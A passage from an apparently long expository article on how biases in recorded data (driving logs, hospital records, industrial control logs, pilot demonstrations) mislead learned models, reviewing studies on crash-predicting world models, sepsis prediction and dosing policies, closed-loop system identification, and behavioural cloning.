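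Some recent work adds dangerous examples to the training data without any practice driving. Many planners now propose several paths, and a second network, the scorer, picks one. Li and colleagues argue that a good planner's proposals are mostly safe, so they give the scorer few training examples near the boundary between safe and unsafe. They took the human driver's recorded path and bent it toward the edge of the road or moved it closer to the car in front. One version might leave a gap of half a meter, while the next might slightly overlap the edge or the car. NAVSIM's simulator then labeled the results.

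The synthetic near misses and violations improved scores only slightly. Adding a scorer to a planner called DiffusionDrive raised its NAVSIM score from 88.3 to about 89.7, and the synthetic examples raised it to 90.1. They added 0.3 points for a second planner. One likely reason for the small gain is that danger was not so rare to begin with, since 16.6% of DiffusionDrive's own proposals led to a collision.

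### Predicting a crash half a second ahead

A world model trained on ordinary driving logs may reproduce the safe endings in those logs. The Wisconsin researchers tested this on two existing models, Vista and GEM. Each takes a camera image and a planned path and generates a short video of what the driver would see next.

The test used 100 dashcam recordings that end in a collision involving the car with the camera. Each model generated a video from one frame shortly before the crash and the car's actual path, with no information about how the other vehicles would move. People who didn't know which model had made each video then judged whether it showed a collision.

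The researchers also trained their own model on nearly equal parts of nuScenes, a standard collection of routine driving, and MM-AU, a collection of real accident videos. After they repeated the turning clips to balance the maneuvers, crashes made up 41% of the training samples. They also added a loss term that gave more weight to the parts of the image containing other road users, because a pedestrian may fill only a few pixels.

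| Videos in which a collision occurs | Vista | GEM | Model with accident video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a second before a real collision (100 scenes) | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| Safe clips from the accident collection (50) | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| Safe clips from nuScenes (100) | at most 1% | at most 1% | at most 1% |

With half a second left, most drivers can do nothing, so uncertainty about the future cannot explain the low figures for Vista and GEM. In one scene, a van crosses in front of the car. The van fades away in Vista's video, and in GEM's the car stops even though the path it was given continues. In another scene, the car closes in on a vehicle ahead, which speeds up just in time in GEM's video.

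The 8% comes from 4 clips out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 19%. Even a 1% rate could be a nuisance in regular use, because a car that queried the model every four seconds would do so 900 times an hour and get up to nine false collisions.

Missing accident data is a plausible reason for the gap between 12% and 86%, but the comparison doesn't isolate it. The new model had trained on other clips from the same accident collection, whereas both the cameras and the events were unfamiliar to Vista and GEM. The models also differ in design. Vista and GEM most often avoided the crash by having their own car leave the path it had been given, which could reflect a bias toward safe outcomes or just a failure to follow the input. Retraining the new model without the accident videos would separate these explanations.

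### Choosing a path by its predicted outcome

A wrong prediction does harm when a car acts on it. If the model generates a safe future for a dangerous path, comparing futures gives no protection. The Wisconsin researchers therefore used the models to choose between paths, with the reward

$$R = S\cdot\frac{5M + 5P + 2C}{12}$$

A standard object detector measures distances in the generated video. $M$ is higher the longer the car keeps at least a meter away from others, $P$ rewards progress (or slowing down, if the model predicts that continuing would be dangerous), and $C$ rewards comfort. $S$ is 1 if nothing comes within half a meter in the next four seconds, and otherwise $t/8$, where $t$ is the time in seconds until something does. If something comes that close after two seconds, the reward is cut to a quarter.

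In one test scene, a pedestrian dummy is crossing the road. With the new model, the reward is 0.06 for driving on and 0.98 for braking. With Vista, the same formula gives 0.75 for driving on and 0.59 for braking, so it rewards the wrong action more.

A larger test used 200 NAVSIM scenes in which two driving policies disagreed and only one proposed a good path. Using Vista to choose between the two paths gave an average NAVSIM score of 0.637 (on a scale from 0 to 1), and using the new model gave 0.783. Always picking the better path would give 0.959.

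Choosing at random would average between 0.48 and 0.58, because each scene pairs a path that scores above 0.9 with one that scores below 0.2. By the same arithmetic, these scores mean that the new model picked the better path in roughly 77% to 82% of the scenes, and Vista in 58% to 66%. The new model is clearly better, but it still chose a failing path about one time in five. The formula's structure and weights come from NAVSIM's own score, which probably helps both models on this benchmark.

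Finally, they collected their own data with a Ford van on a controlled route in Fitchburg, Wisconsin. In six trials, someone pulled a pedestrian dummy on a cart across the van's path, sometimes from behind a parked car. A human drove throughout at about 2 to 4 meters per second. Afterward, they picked ten moments from each trial, five before the dummy started to cross and five while the driver was responding to it. At each moment, they had each model choose between driving on and braking, and counted the driver's action as correct.

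| Correct choices | Vista | Model with accident video |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crossing (30 moments) | 100% | 90% |
| During the crossing (30 moments) | 30% | 100% |

The new model had never trained on data from this van, so it had not just memorized the look of the accident collection. In all three of its mistakes, it braked slightly too early. But the 60 moments came from only six trials, so they amount to far fewer than 60 independent tests, and every trial involved the same kind of conflict at little more than walking or jogging speed.

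The model never controlled the van and could not have done so. Generating one video takes about 23 seconds, so comparing the 20 paths DiffusionDrive proposes at a time would take almost eight minutes if done one after another. The model's input also shows only what is in front of the van.

### Conflicts that could have gone either way

Accident videos have the opposite selection bias from driving logs. Nearly every conflict in nuScenes ends safely, while every crash clip in MM-AU ends in a crash. A model trained on both can learn that a vehicle half a meter away in dashcam footage means a collision, but it has little evidence about how often such a moment ends in one. Mixing the two datasets in different proportions would presumably change the model's predictions, even though the actual risk of a crash would be the same.

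Wald could correct for the missing bombers because he knew how many planes had set out. A similar correction for driving logs would require knowing how many conflicts of each kind occurred, including those that didn't lead to a crash, and how many did.

The false-alarm test does not settle this, because its safe clips are mostly easy ones. Those from the accident collection come from the start of a video, before anything unusual happens. A model that generated a crash whenever another vehicle came close would pass this test and also do well on the 100 accident scenes. In the field trials, the early braking came just before the dummy moved, which fits either sensible caution or a bias toward generating crashes. A harder test would use recordings of near misses in which the other driver braked in time, cut off half a second before the closest approach.

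## Clinical records

Unlike driving logs, which contain almost no crashes, hospital records contain many deaths. In one American intensive-care database, 16.4% of 79,073 patients with sepsis died in the hospital. Such records give a learning system plenty of examples of bad outcomes, but they don't show how the same patients would have fared under different treatment. Doctors also give the most treatment to the patients who worry them most.

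### Asthma and pneumonia

In a hypothetical example, a hospital admits 1,000 pneumonia patients in a year, and 100 of them also have asthma. Without intensive care, 30% of the asthma patients would die. The doctors know this, so they send them all to intensive care, and only 5% die. The other 900 patients receive ordinary care, and 10% die.

| Patients | Number | Recorded deaths | Recorded death rate | Death rate without intensive care |
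|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 100 | 5 | 5% | 30% |
| Without asthma | 900 | 90 | 10% | 10% |

A model trained to predict death from these records will associate asthma with half the risk. This prediction is correct as long as doctors keep treating patients as they do now. But if the hospital uses the model to decide who needs intensive care, asthma patients will look like the safest group. If they lose their places, 30 of them will die instead of 5. Retraining on the next year's records would correct the model, but only after 25 additional deaths.

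Epidemiologists call it confounding by indication when the reason for giving a treatment also affects the outcome, as it does here. The records show which patients have asthma, but not what happens to asthma patients who aren't rushed to intensive care.

The example simplifies a real case. In the mid-1990s, a large American project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that neural networks were the most accurate method. But another system, which learned readable rules from the same kind of data, produced a rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying. Those patients had usually gone straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general.

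The researchers could have corrected the asthma error in the networks, but they rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else they had learned. For instance, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, which would have made them look low-risk in the data. The project used logistic regression instead. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but stored it in a single weight that the researchers could easily change.

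Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on one of the project's data sets, which has 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. The model adds up a separate curve for each input and a few terms for pairs of inputs:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i\neq j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

where $y$ is death, $x_j$ is an input such as age, and $g$ converts a probability to a scale on which effects add. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression, and the asthma effect was there again. So were two patterns that the 1990s rules had not revealed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since such patients may get care earlier and more of it.

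A doctor can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The size of the increase has to come from medical knowledge, because the records would look the same whether untreated asthma patients died at 30% or at 60%. Retraining without the asthma input may not remove the problem, because wheezing and chronic lung disease are also inputs and could carry much of the same pattern. Lee's drone similarly copied its measured velocity once its last command was hidden.

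### The doctor's suspicion as a predictor

Doctors' judgment gets into the record in other ways besides treatment. Caruana and colleagues' model also assigned a lower risk to patients who had not had a blood urea nitrogen test, which measures kidney function. Doctors probably don't order this test for people who look healthy.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured this effect across 272 laboratory tests, using the records of all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in one year. For 233 of the tests, having the test ordered, whatever its result, was associated with whether the patient was alive three years later. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing of a single test (the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the last such test) predicted survival better than its result did.

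Their clearest example is the white blood cell count, which is often abnormal in people with infections or blood cancers.

| White cell count | Result | Three-year survival |
|---|---|---|
| Taken at 4 a.m. | Normal | 85.4% |
| Taken at 4 p.m. | Too low | 93.0% |
| Taken at 4 p.m. | Too high | 91.4% |
| Less than a day after the last count | Normal | 78.9% |
| At least a year after the last count | Too low | 97.4% |
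| At least a year after the last count | Too high | 95.3% |

A normal blood test result at 4 in the morning is a worse sign than an abnormal one in the afternoon, because doctors rarely draw blood at that hour from anyone who isn't seriously ill. Agniel and colleagues found that the difference between hospital inpatients and people visiting a clinic explained only part of this pattern.

Researchers can mistake clinicians' sampling habits for biology. According to a 2024 review, *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a daily rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients first seemed biological. Later work traced it at least partly to staff taking more samples from sicker patients.

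A model meant to warn doctors about an illness has a serious problem if it relies on signs that they already suspect it. An order for a blood culture can be such a sign for sepsis, a life-threatening failure of the organs caused by an infection. Like the brake light in the causal confusion experiments, the order appears only once a doctor has begun to suspect sepsis. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how much a widely used model depends on such signs. The model, made by the medical-records company Epic, gives every inpatient a risk score every 20 minutes, and its inputs include antibiotics.

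Kamran and colleagues scored the model three times on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, each time cutting off the predictions at an earlier point. Of these stays, 4.9% involved sepsis. The AUROC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
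|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign that doctors were treating or testing for it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model does no better than picking patients at random, which would give 4.9% with sepsis. The middle row shows the usual way to test such models, which is less fair than it seems because in 84.8% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians, who would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the official definition applied.

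Copying the doctors explains only part of the drop, because there is also less information of every kind earlier in a stay. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without using doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. This fall was 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so the greater difficulty of predicting earlier in a stay may account for more than half of the decline. The study covers only one medical center. A spokesperson for Epic replied in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) that other organizations, with different workflows, had published on the model's benefits for patients.

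An alert that depends on doctors' suspicions could also become less effective as staff rely on it. If they order fewer tests based on their own hunches, the alert loses some of the signals that trigger it.

### When no careful doctor gives the drug

Statisticians can often correct for confounding by indication if the records are detailed enough. Suppose a drug reduces the death rate from 60% to 40% in severe cases and has no effect on the 5% death rate in mild cases. Doctors give the drug to 90 of 100 severe patients and 10 of 100 mild ones.

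On average, 36.5 of the 100 treated patients die (36 severe cases and 0.5 mild), compared with 10.5 of the 100 untreated patients. The treated patients die more than three times as often even though the drug saves lives.

If the record says who was severe, reweighting of the kind that Wald used can correct for this. The weight is $1/p(a \mid x)$, where $p(a \mid x)$ is the probability that a patient with features $x$ receives treatment $a$:

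$$E[Y_a] = E\!\left[\frac{\mathbf 1\{A=a\}\,Y}{p(a\mid X)}\right]$$

Here $Y_a$ is the outcome if everyone received treatment $a$, and the indicator $\mathbf 1\{A=a\}$ is 1 for patients who received $a$ and 0 for the rest. Each of the 10 untreated severe cases counts ten times. The estimated death rates are 32.5% without the drug and 22.5% with it, and both are correct.

The formula needs $p(a \mid x)$ to be above zero for every kind of patient, a condition called positivity. Better doctors make this condition harder to satisfy. If they learn that the drug works and give it to 99 of the 100 severe cases, the one untreated patient is weighted to represent all 100, and the estimated death rate without the drug is 2.5% if that patient lives and 52.5% if not. That patient is probably also unusual, someone who refused treatment or was already dying. If all 100 severe cases receive the drug, there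 is no untreated patient to weight. Similarly, if no careful doctor gives a drug to patients with kidney failure, their records can't be used to estimate its effect on those patients.

Hospitals have one advantage over the drivers on the mountain road because doctors disagree about treatment. When one hospital starts a drug early and another starts it late for similar patients, the records cover both choices. If every hospital followed the same guideline, this variation would disappear, whether or not the guideline was right.

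### The AI Clinician

Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, but they differ widely on how much of each to give. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to these dosing decisions in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018).

The researchers divided each patient's record into four-hour steps and grouped the steps into 750 states by similarity. Each action combined one of five dose levels for fluids with one of five for vasopressors, giving 25 possible actions. A policy gained 100 points at the end if the patient survived and lost 100 if the patient died. The researchers counted how often each action led from one state to another in the records of 13,666 patients at a Boston hospital, then calculated the policy with the highest expected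 score.

The 13,000 or so patients, with up to 18 steps each, supply at most about 246,000 decisions. That is an average of 13 for each of the 18,750 combinations of state and action, and doctors mostly choose a few actions in each state. Komorowski and colleagues therefore left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so the system recommends only treatments that doctors chose fairly often. This restriction is similar to the pessimism in offline reinforcement learning, but milder.

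The researchers also had to guess at doctors' reasons. When a dying patient's family and doctors agree to stop treatment, the record shows that vasopressors stopped and the patient died, and a learner could mistake this for a treatment error. The researchers excluded patients who fitted this pattern. They could not identify patients whose sepsis nobody suspected, because the definition of sepsis requires that a doctor ordered antibiotics and cultures.

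To test the policy without treating anyone, they used the records of 79,073 other patients from 128 hospitals. The method, weighted importance sampling, gives each record a weight according to how much likelier the AI policy was than the doctors to choose the recorded treatments:

$$\rho = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

For this purpose, the AI policy took its preferred action 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% among the other 24. Each step on which the doctor chose a different action therefore divides the numerator by about 2,400. If doctors agreed with the policy on half of all steps, independently, all 18 steps would match for one in 262,144 patients, which is more patients than the database holds. Real agreement comes in clusters, so there will be more full matches, but many will be patients who needed little treatment.

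The estimated value was 56.9 for the doctors and 84.5 for the AI. Points count 1% less for each step they are delayed, so survival at the end of an 18-step record is worth $100 \times 0.99^{17}$, or 84.3. With the actual death rate of 16.4%, the average would be $84.3 \times (1 - 2 \times 0.164)$, or 56.6, which agrees with the estimate for the doctors. The estimate for the AI is roughly what the formula gives if nobody dies. The calculation is approximate because some records are shorter. Nobody believes that better dosing would prevent every death from sepsis. More likely, nearly all the weight fell on a few records of patients who survived.

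Komorowski and colleagues also reported that patients died least often when their doses matched the AI's advice, and more often the further the doses departed from it. Confounding by indication could produce this pattern even if following the advice had no benefit. Doctors' doses are usually close to the advice when a patient is stable. When a patient is failing, doctors raise the dose repeatedly, which can take it far from the advice.

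Critics responded soon after publication. *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* went beyond the averages and examined the treatments that the system would have chosen for individual patients. The original team (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues) supplied further technical detail in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They had said from the start that the system would need testing in clinical trials.

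### Four hazards

Several members of the team next asked whether the system made obviously dangerous choices. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, had experts define four hazards:

- giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure;
- giving the maximum dose of vasopressor to a patient with high blood pressure;
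- giving no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins, a sign of too little fluid;
- giving the maximum dose of fluid to a patient who already has too much.

At 984,269 recorded decision points, doctors made a hazardous choice 21,489 times. The AI Clinician would have made one 20,079 times. Festor and colleagues then retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous choice, and the number fell to 18,929, 12% below the doctors' figure.

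The penalty adds knowledge that the outcomes lack, much as the safety reward did for Waymo's simulated cars, but this knowledge is crude. Doctors left low blood pressure untreated in more than half of the cases that met the first definition, and Festor and colleagues found that these patients tended to be less sick by other measures. The doctors may have seen that a patient was awake and comfortable and judged the low pressure acceptable. If so, the penalty teaches the system to treat people whom an expert had good reason to leave untreated. The researchers acknowledge that the data lack some of the relevant context.

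### When to start vasopressin

The most prominent successor addresses a narrower question. Patients in septic shock usually get the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and doctors disagree about when to add a second, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (JAMA, 2025), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues trained a policy on data from 3,608 patients in California and evaluated it mainly on data from 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals.

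The policy would have given vasopressin to 87% of those patients, while their doctors gave it to 31%. When treatment agreed with the policy, the adjusted odds of death were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated how strong a hidden factor would have to be to produce this result by itself. When an outcome is common, an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 0.9. With $R = 1/0.9$, the answer, known as the E-value, is

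$$R + \sqrt{R(R-1)} \approx 1.46$$

A factor that made agreement with the policy 1.46 times as likely, and improved survival by a similar ratio, could explain the whole effect. Factors that strong are not unusual in intensive care. The records lacked the source of the infection and how quickly doctors brought it under control, for example by draining an abscess. The result also lost statistical significance when the model used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, or different weights in the reward.

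The records contain few examples of the recommended treatment in the cases where the policy departs most from what doctors did. For at least 5,698 of the 10,217 patients, the policy recommended a drug that their doctors never gave them. Other patients with similar records did receive it, so positivity may hold for the recorded features, but the doctors who saw the patients might not have considered them similar.

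Randomized trials avoid this problem because chance decides who gets the drug. According to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal of the study, earlier randomized trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in deaths. Those trials did not test this timing rule. Kalimouttou and colleagues write that bedside use requires randomized trials. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the intensive-care doctor Natalie Achamallah cautions that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

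### Doctors with imperfect advice

A randomized experiment did appear in October 2026, in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), but its subjects were doctors and it used written cases instead of patients. The work began with old records. The system compares a patient with the most similar past patients and recommends the treatment with the lowest predicted risk of death. On 6,928 patients it had not trained on, its estimated value was 2.97 points higher than the doctors'. When several organ systems were abnormal, which is probably when a doctor most wants help, it was 2.98 points lower. That second difference could be chance by itself, but the drop between the two kinds of case was statistically significant.

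The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six complex cases each. A panel of five sepsis experts had scored every possible treatment.

| Advice shown | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

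Doctors who saw a single recommendation did far better than they would have by always following it. When the advice was poor, they often picked a treatment one step away from it, which was usually a good choice. However, their advantage over doctors without advice was not statistically significant, and the cases were written descriptions, so patient outcomes could not be observed.

None of these studies treated a patient on a system's advice.

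| Study | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Komorowski and colleagues, 2018 | Old records |
| Festor and colleagues, 2022 | Old records |
| Kalimouttou and colleagues, 2025 | Old records |
| Sivaraman and colleagues, 2026 | Old records, and physicians deciding on written cases |

A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, also describes most of the evidence on AI for fluid treatment as retrospective. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the vasopressin team plans to use its model in real clinical settings.

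### Learning from deaths what to avoid

Finding the best treatment requires comparing all the alternatives, including those that doctors rarely tried. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) sets the easier goal of finding treatments that often precede a dead end, a state in which the patient will die whatever anyone does next.

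Their method gives a death a reward of −1 and everything else 0, without discounting. The best achievable value of treatment $a$ in state $s$, written $Q_D(s,a)$, then lies between −1 and 0, and the rule for a safe policy $\pi$ is

$$\pi(a\mid s) \le 1 + Q_D(s,a)$$

If a treatment leads to a dead end 80% of the time, $Q_D$ is at most −0.8, and the policy may choose that treatment no more than 20% of the time. It may never choose a treatment that always leads to a dead end. A second network learns the chance of recovery in the same way and is used to check the first. In intensive-care records of sepsis patients, Fatemi and colleagues found states that looked like dead ends, and differences between the treatments that are secure under their method and those that doctors gave.

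The recorded deaths are useful here, but "whatever anyone does next" can cover only what doctors did next in the records. A state looks hopeless if nobody tried the treatment that could have saved the patient. Last-resort treatments will also look deadly, because doctors use them on patients who are already close to death. Like the sepsis policies above, the method has been tested only on old records.

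Warnings may be easier to learn from records than recommendations, but Sivaraman and colleagues' results suggest that they may be harder for doctors to use. Doctors who saw only options to avoid made the fewest optimal choices, and 23 participants wrote that they would rather see what to do. When the system wrongly warned against a good treatment, doctors chose it 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without advice.

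### A robot that practices recovery

Researchers can record demonstrations specifically to train surgical robots, and can include mistakes that are missing from a good surgeon's ordinary operations. In 2025, a team led by Johns Hopkins University described SRT-H, a system that imitates the part of a gallbladder removal in which the surgeon clips and cuts the duct and artery connecting the organ to the body. This part has 17 steps. One policy takes camera images as input and produces short instructions in words, and a second policy turns each instruction into instrument movements.

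Both policies learned by imitation from about 17 hours of demonstrations on pig tissue. The data included corrective demonstrations, so the first policy can also issue instructions for recovering from errors, such as moving an arm back before another attempt. In the main test, the robot completed all 17 steps on each of eight previously unseen gallbladders without human help, and it recovered from its own errors.

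After eight successes, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 31%, at the 95% confidence level. The gallbladders also came from dead pigs, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing. The demonstrations could therefore show how to recover from a missed grasp, but not how to stop a bleeding artery.

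## Industrial control logs

Industrial control logs contain little evidence about what would happen if somebody changed the controls. In a factory or power station, a control system reacts to the same readings in the same way every time, and good operators use it to hold temperatures, pressures and flows at fixed values. Plants store years of readings, often several a minute, but most of them barely change. Hospital records, by contrast, cover several treatments for similar patients because doctors disagree.

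### Two reactors with one log

Suppose a heater keeps a chemical reactor at a target temperature. Let $y(t)$ be the deviation from the target at step $t$, and $u(t)$ the heating above or below its usual level. Then

$$y(t+1) = a\,y(t) + b\,u(t) + \text{noise}$$

where $b$ is the effect of the heater and $a$ determines how a deviation develops by itself. Some reactions give off more heat as they warm up, so $a$ can exceed 1. The controller follows the rule $u = -ky$, which turns the equation into

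$$y(t+1) = (a - bk)\,y(t) + \text{noise}$$

The log identifies $k$ and the combined factor $a - bk$, but not $a$ and $b$ separately.

| | Reactor 1 | Reactor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1.2 | 0.85 |
| $b$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| $a - bk$ with $k = 0.7$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $a - bk$ with $k = 0.1$ | 1.1 | 0.8 |

With $k = 0.7$, deviations halve at each step in both reactors, and no amount of data distinguishes them. If an engineer weakened the control to $k = 0.1$, as one might, deviations in reactor 2 would still shrink by 20% per step, but those in reactor 1 would grow by 10%, and a deviation of 1 degree would reach about 11 degrees after 25 steps.

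The heater's record is misleading by itself. Because $y = -u/0.7$, fitting the log gives $y(t+1) = -0.71\,u(t)$ plus noise, as if heating cooled the reactor. This happens because the controller turns up the heat when the reactor is cold, and the reactor is still somewhat cold one step later. This is confounding by indication again, with a heater in place of a drug. If the control were perfect ($a - bk = 0$), the heater would seem to have no effect.

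A clone of this controller needs only $k$, which the log gives exactly. It would run the reactor as well as the original as long as the reactor stays the same. The missing information matters when someone wants to improve the control or when the equipment changes with age.

Outside knowledge can help engineers identify the parameters. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) explains that a controller can prevent engineers from identifying parameters they could identify without it, depending on what they already know. For example, if the heater's specifications give $b = 1$, engineers can calculate $a = 1.2$ from the log.

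### Test signals

The classical remedy is to add a known test signal $d$ to the control, so that $u = -ky + d$ and

$$y(t+1) = (a-bk)\,y(t) + b\,d(t) + \text{noise}$$

Since $d$ does not depend on the temperature, the response to $d$ reveals $b$, and $a$ follows. Adding noise to an expert's demonstrations works on the same principle.

The signal can be small if the engineer runs it for long enough. Suppose $d$ switches at random between plus and minus a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. In reactor 1, this widens the spread of the temperature by about half a percent. After 6,400 steps, or four and a half days at one step per minute, the estimate of $b$ has a 95% margin of error of about 0.25, just enough to distinguish 1 from 0.5.

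The signal must also vary in enough ways. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) gives the standard definition. A signal is persistently exciting of order $n$ if

$$E\left[\begin{pmatrix} d_{t-1}\\ \vdots\\ d_{t-n}\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} d_{t-1} & \cdots & d_{t-n}\end{pmatrix}\right] \succ 0$$

which means that no fixed weighted sum of its last $n$ values is always zero. A constant signal has order 1, because each value minus the one before is zero. A single sine wave has order 2, and a sequence of coin flips satisfies the condition for every $n$. More complicated plants need higher orders. The paper also designs signals that keep the disturbance of the plant's output within a set limit.

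Two other remedies use changes that operators may make anyway:

- **Setpoint changes.** If the operator moves the target by $r$, the control becomes $u = -k(y - r)$, so the change acts as a test signal of size $kr$.
- **Switching between controllers.** Reducing $k$ from 0.7 to 0.5 changes the combined factor from 0.5 to 0.7 in reactor 1 and to 0.6 in reactor 2. Two settings give two equations for the two unknowns, and both reactors remain stable throughout.

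Clumsy control can help too. If the controller always reacts one step late, the heating is no longer proportional to the current temperature, so the log is enough to identify both $a$ and $b$.

In work published in 2018, Google deliberately varied the cooling controls in a data center. A few hours of randomized changes were enough to learn a model that outperformed the standard controllers.

### Searching years of plant history

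Many plants avoid such experiments because they disturb production. Manikandan and Rengaswamy (2019), in *Hierarchical Multilabel Segmentation for System Identification Using Historical Data*, note that step tests take time and may not pay for themselves. The alternative is to search old data for stretches where something happened to vary, but these are scattered among long periods of insignificant variation, interruptions and slow disturbances.

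In one such search, a program scanned 37 months of data from 195 control loops at a chemical plant, about 1.15 billion samples. It looked for stretches in which someone had moved a setpoint or adjusted a control by hand. It then checked whether the output varied, whether the equations had a reliable solution, and whether past control values helped predict the output. About 1.45% of the samples passed, or 16 days per loop. Many of the selected stretches came from flow loops, whose setpoints changed often. The program also found every stretch in which engineers were known to have run experiments.

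The figure is low partly because the method skipped every period with a constant setpoint. The researchers excluded these periods because they had very rarely produced useful models, even when the theory allowed it. But the program evaluated each loop separately and looked only for data that would support a simple linear model. A policy that coordinates dozens of controls also needs examples in which the controls vary in different combinations, and these are presumably rarer.

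### Cloning operators who cannot explain their skill

Logs contain more variation when a person controls a machine by hand. Around 1990, Donald Michie and colleagues began to clone the behavior of such operators, starting with balancing a pole on a cart. Sammut (1996), in *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, explains the appeal using container cranes. Some crane operators perform much better than their colleagues and automatic systems but cannot say how.

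In *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* (Bratko, 1997), eight students learned to control a simulated pole and cart using only four bars on a screen, without knowing what the bars stood for. Two of those who succeeded spent about a week trying to write their method down as a program. None of their programs completed the task, although a one-line formula can do it. One of the two later recorded two careful runs from opposite ends of the track, and a learning program did produce several working controllers from them. But the controller that Bratko examined reversed its push about five times as often as the student had, so it had not recovered the student's method.

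*A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes the best-known project, in which three people each flew the same route 30 times in a flight simulator, from takeoff to landing, and produced about 90,000 logged events. A learning program built a separate decision tree for each of four controls in each of seven stages of the flight. It did this separately for each pilot, because one pilot might hold altitude with the throttle and another with the elevators.

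The log recorded an event only when the pilot moved a control, so it left out decisions to do nothing. It also did not show what the pilot was reacting to. People take at least a second to respond, and pilots often prepare a response in advance, so the software paired each action with the state a fixed time earlier, on the assumption that this was close enough.

The clones could fly the whole route, and more smoothly than the pilots who trained them. Pruning the trees had removed the effects of the pilots' inconsistency and of their corrections after moments of inattention. It may also have removed some useful examples of recovery.

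A clone could fail completely outside the range of the recorded flights. Bain and Sammut say this happened because the clone had no representation of goals or of how actions achieve them, so it could not find another way to reach a goal. Bratko adds that a given set of data did not reliably produce a working clone, and that clones coped badly with changes to the task.

The proposed repair was to learn goals and effects separately. Bain and Sammut's GRAIL learns one set of rules for what the pilot is aiming at, such as a certain nose angle at a certain height, and another for what the controls do. For takeoff, it needed one recorded flight instead of 30, and its rules took 65 lines of code instead of 221. It could approach the runway but, unlike the older clones, could not yet land, and the expected gain in robustness was untested. In later work, Suc and Bratko's *Problem Decomposition for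 Behavioural Cloning* reports that learning the operator's trajectories and the system's dynamics separately had usually worked better than direct cloning. Suc et al., in *Learning to Fly Simple and Robust*, found that pilot clones built indirectly were simpler and more robust.

This approach requires a log that shows what the controls do. A flight log with takeoffs, turns and landings shows this, but a log from a reactor held at one temperature does not.

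### Coal-fired power stations

Offline reinforcement learning learns only from operators' logs but tries to outperform the operators. In a 600-megawatt coal-fired unit, improving combustion efficiency by 0.5% can save more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) trained policies for this on one to two years of data from power stations in China, recorded by more than 800 sensors every 20 to 30 seconds.

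They could not let an untrained policy experiment on a boiler, so they built a simulator from the same log. Its predictions are unreliable where the log has few examples, and DeepThermal handles this in two ways. It adds small random changes to the simulator's inputs and discards a simulated step if the prediction changes too much. It then estimates how common the remaining states and actions are in the log. If this score $p$ falls below a threshold $l$, the reward $r$ shrinks to

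$$\frac{r}{1 + \kappa\,(l - p)}$$

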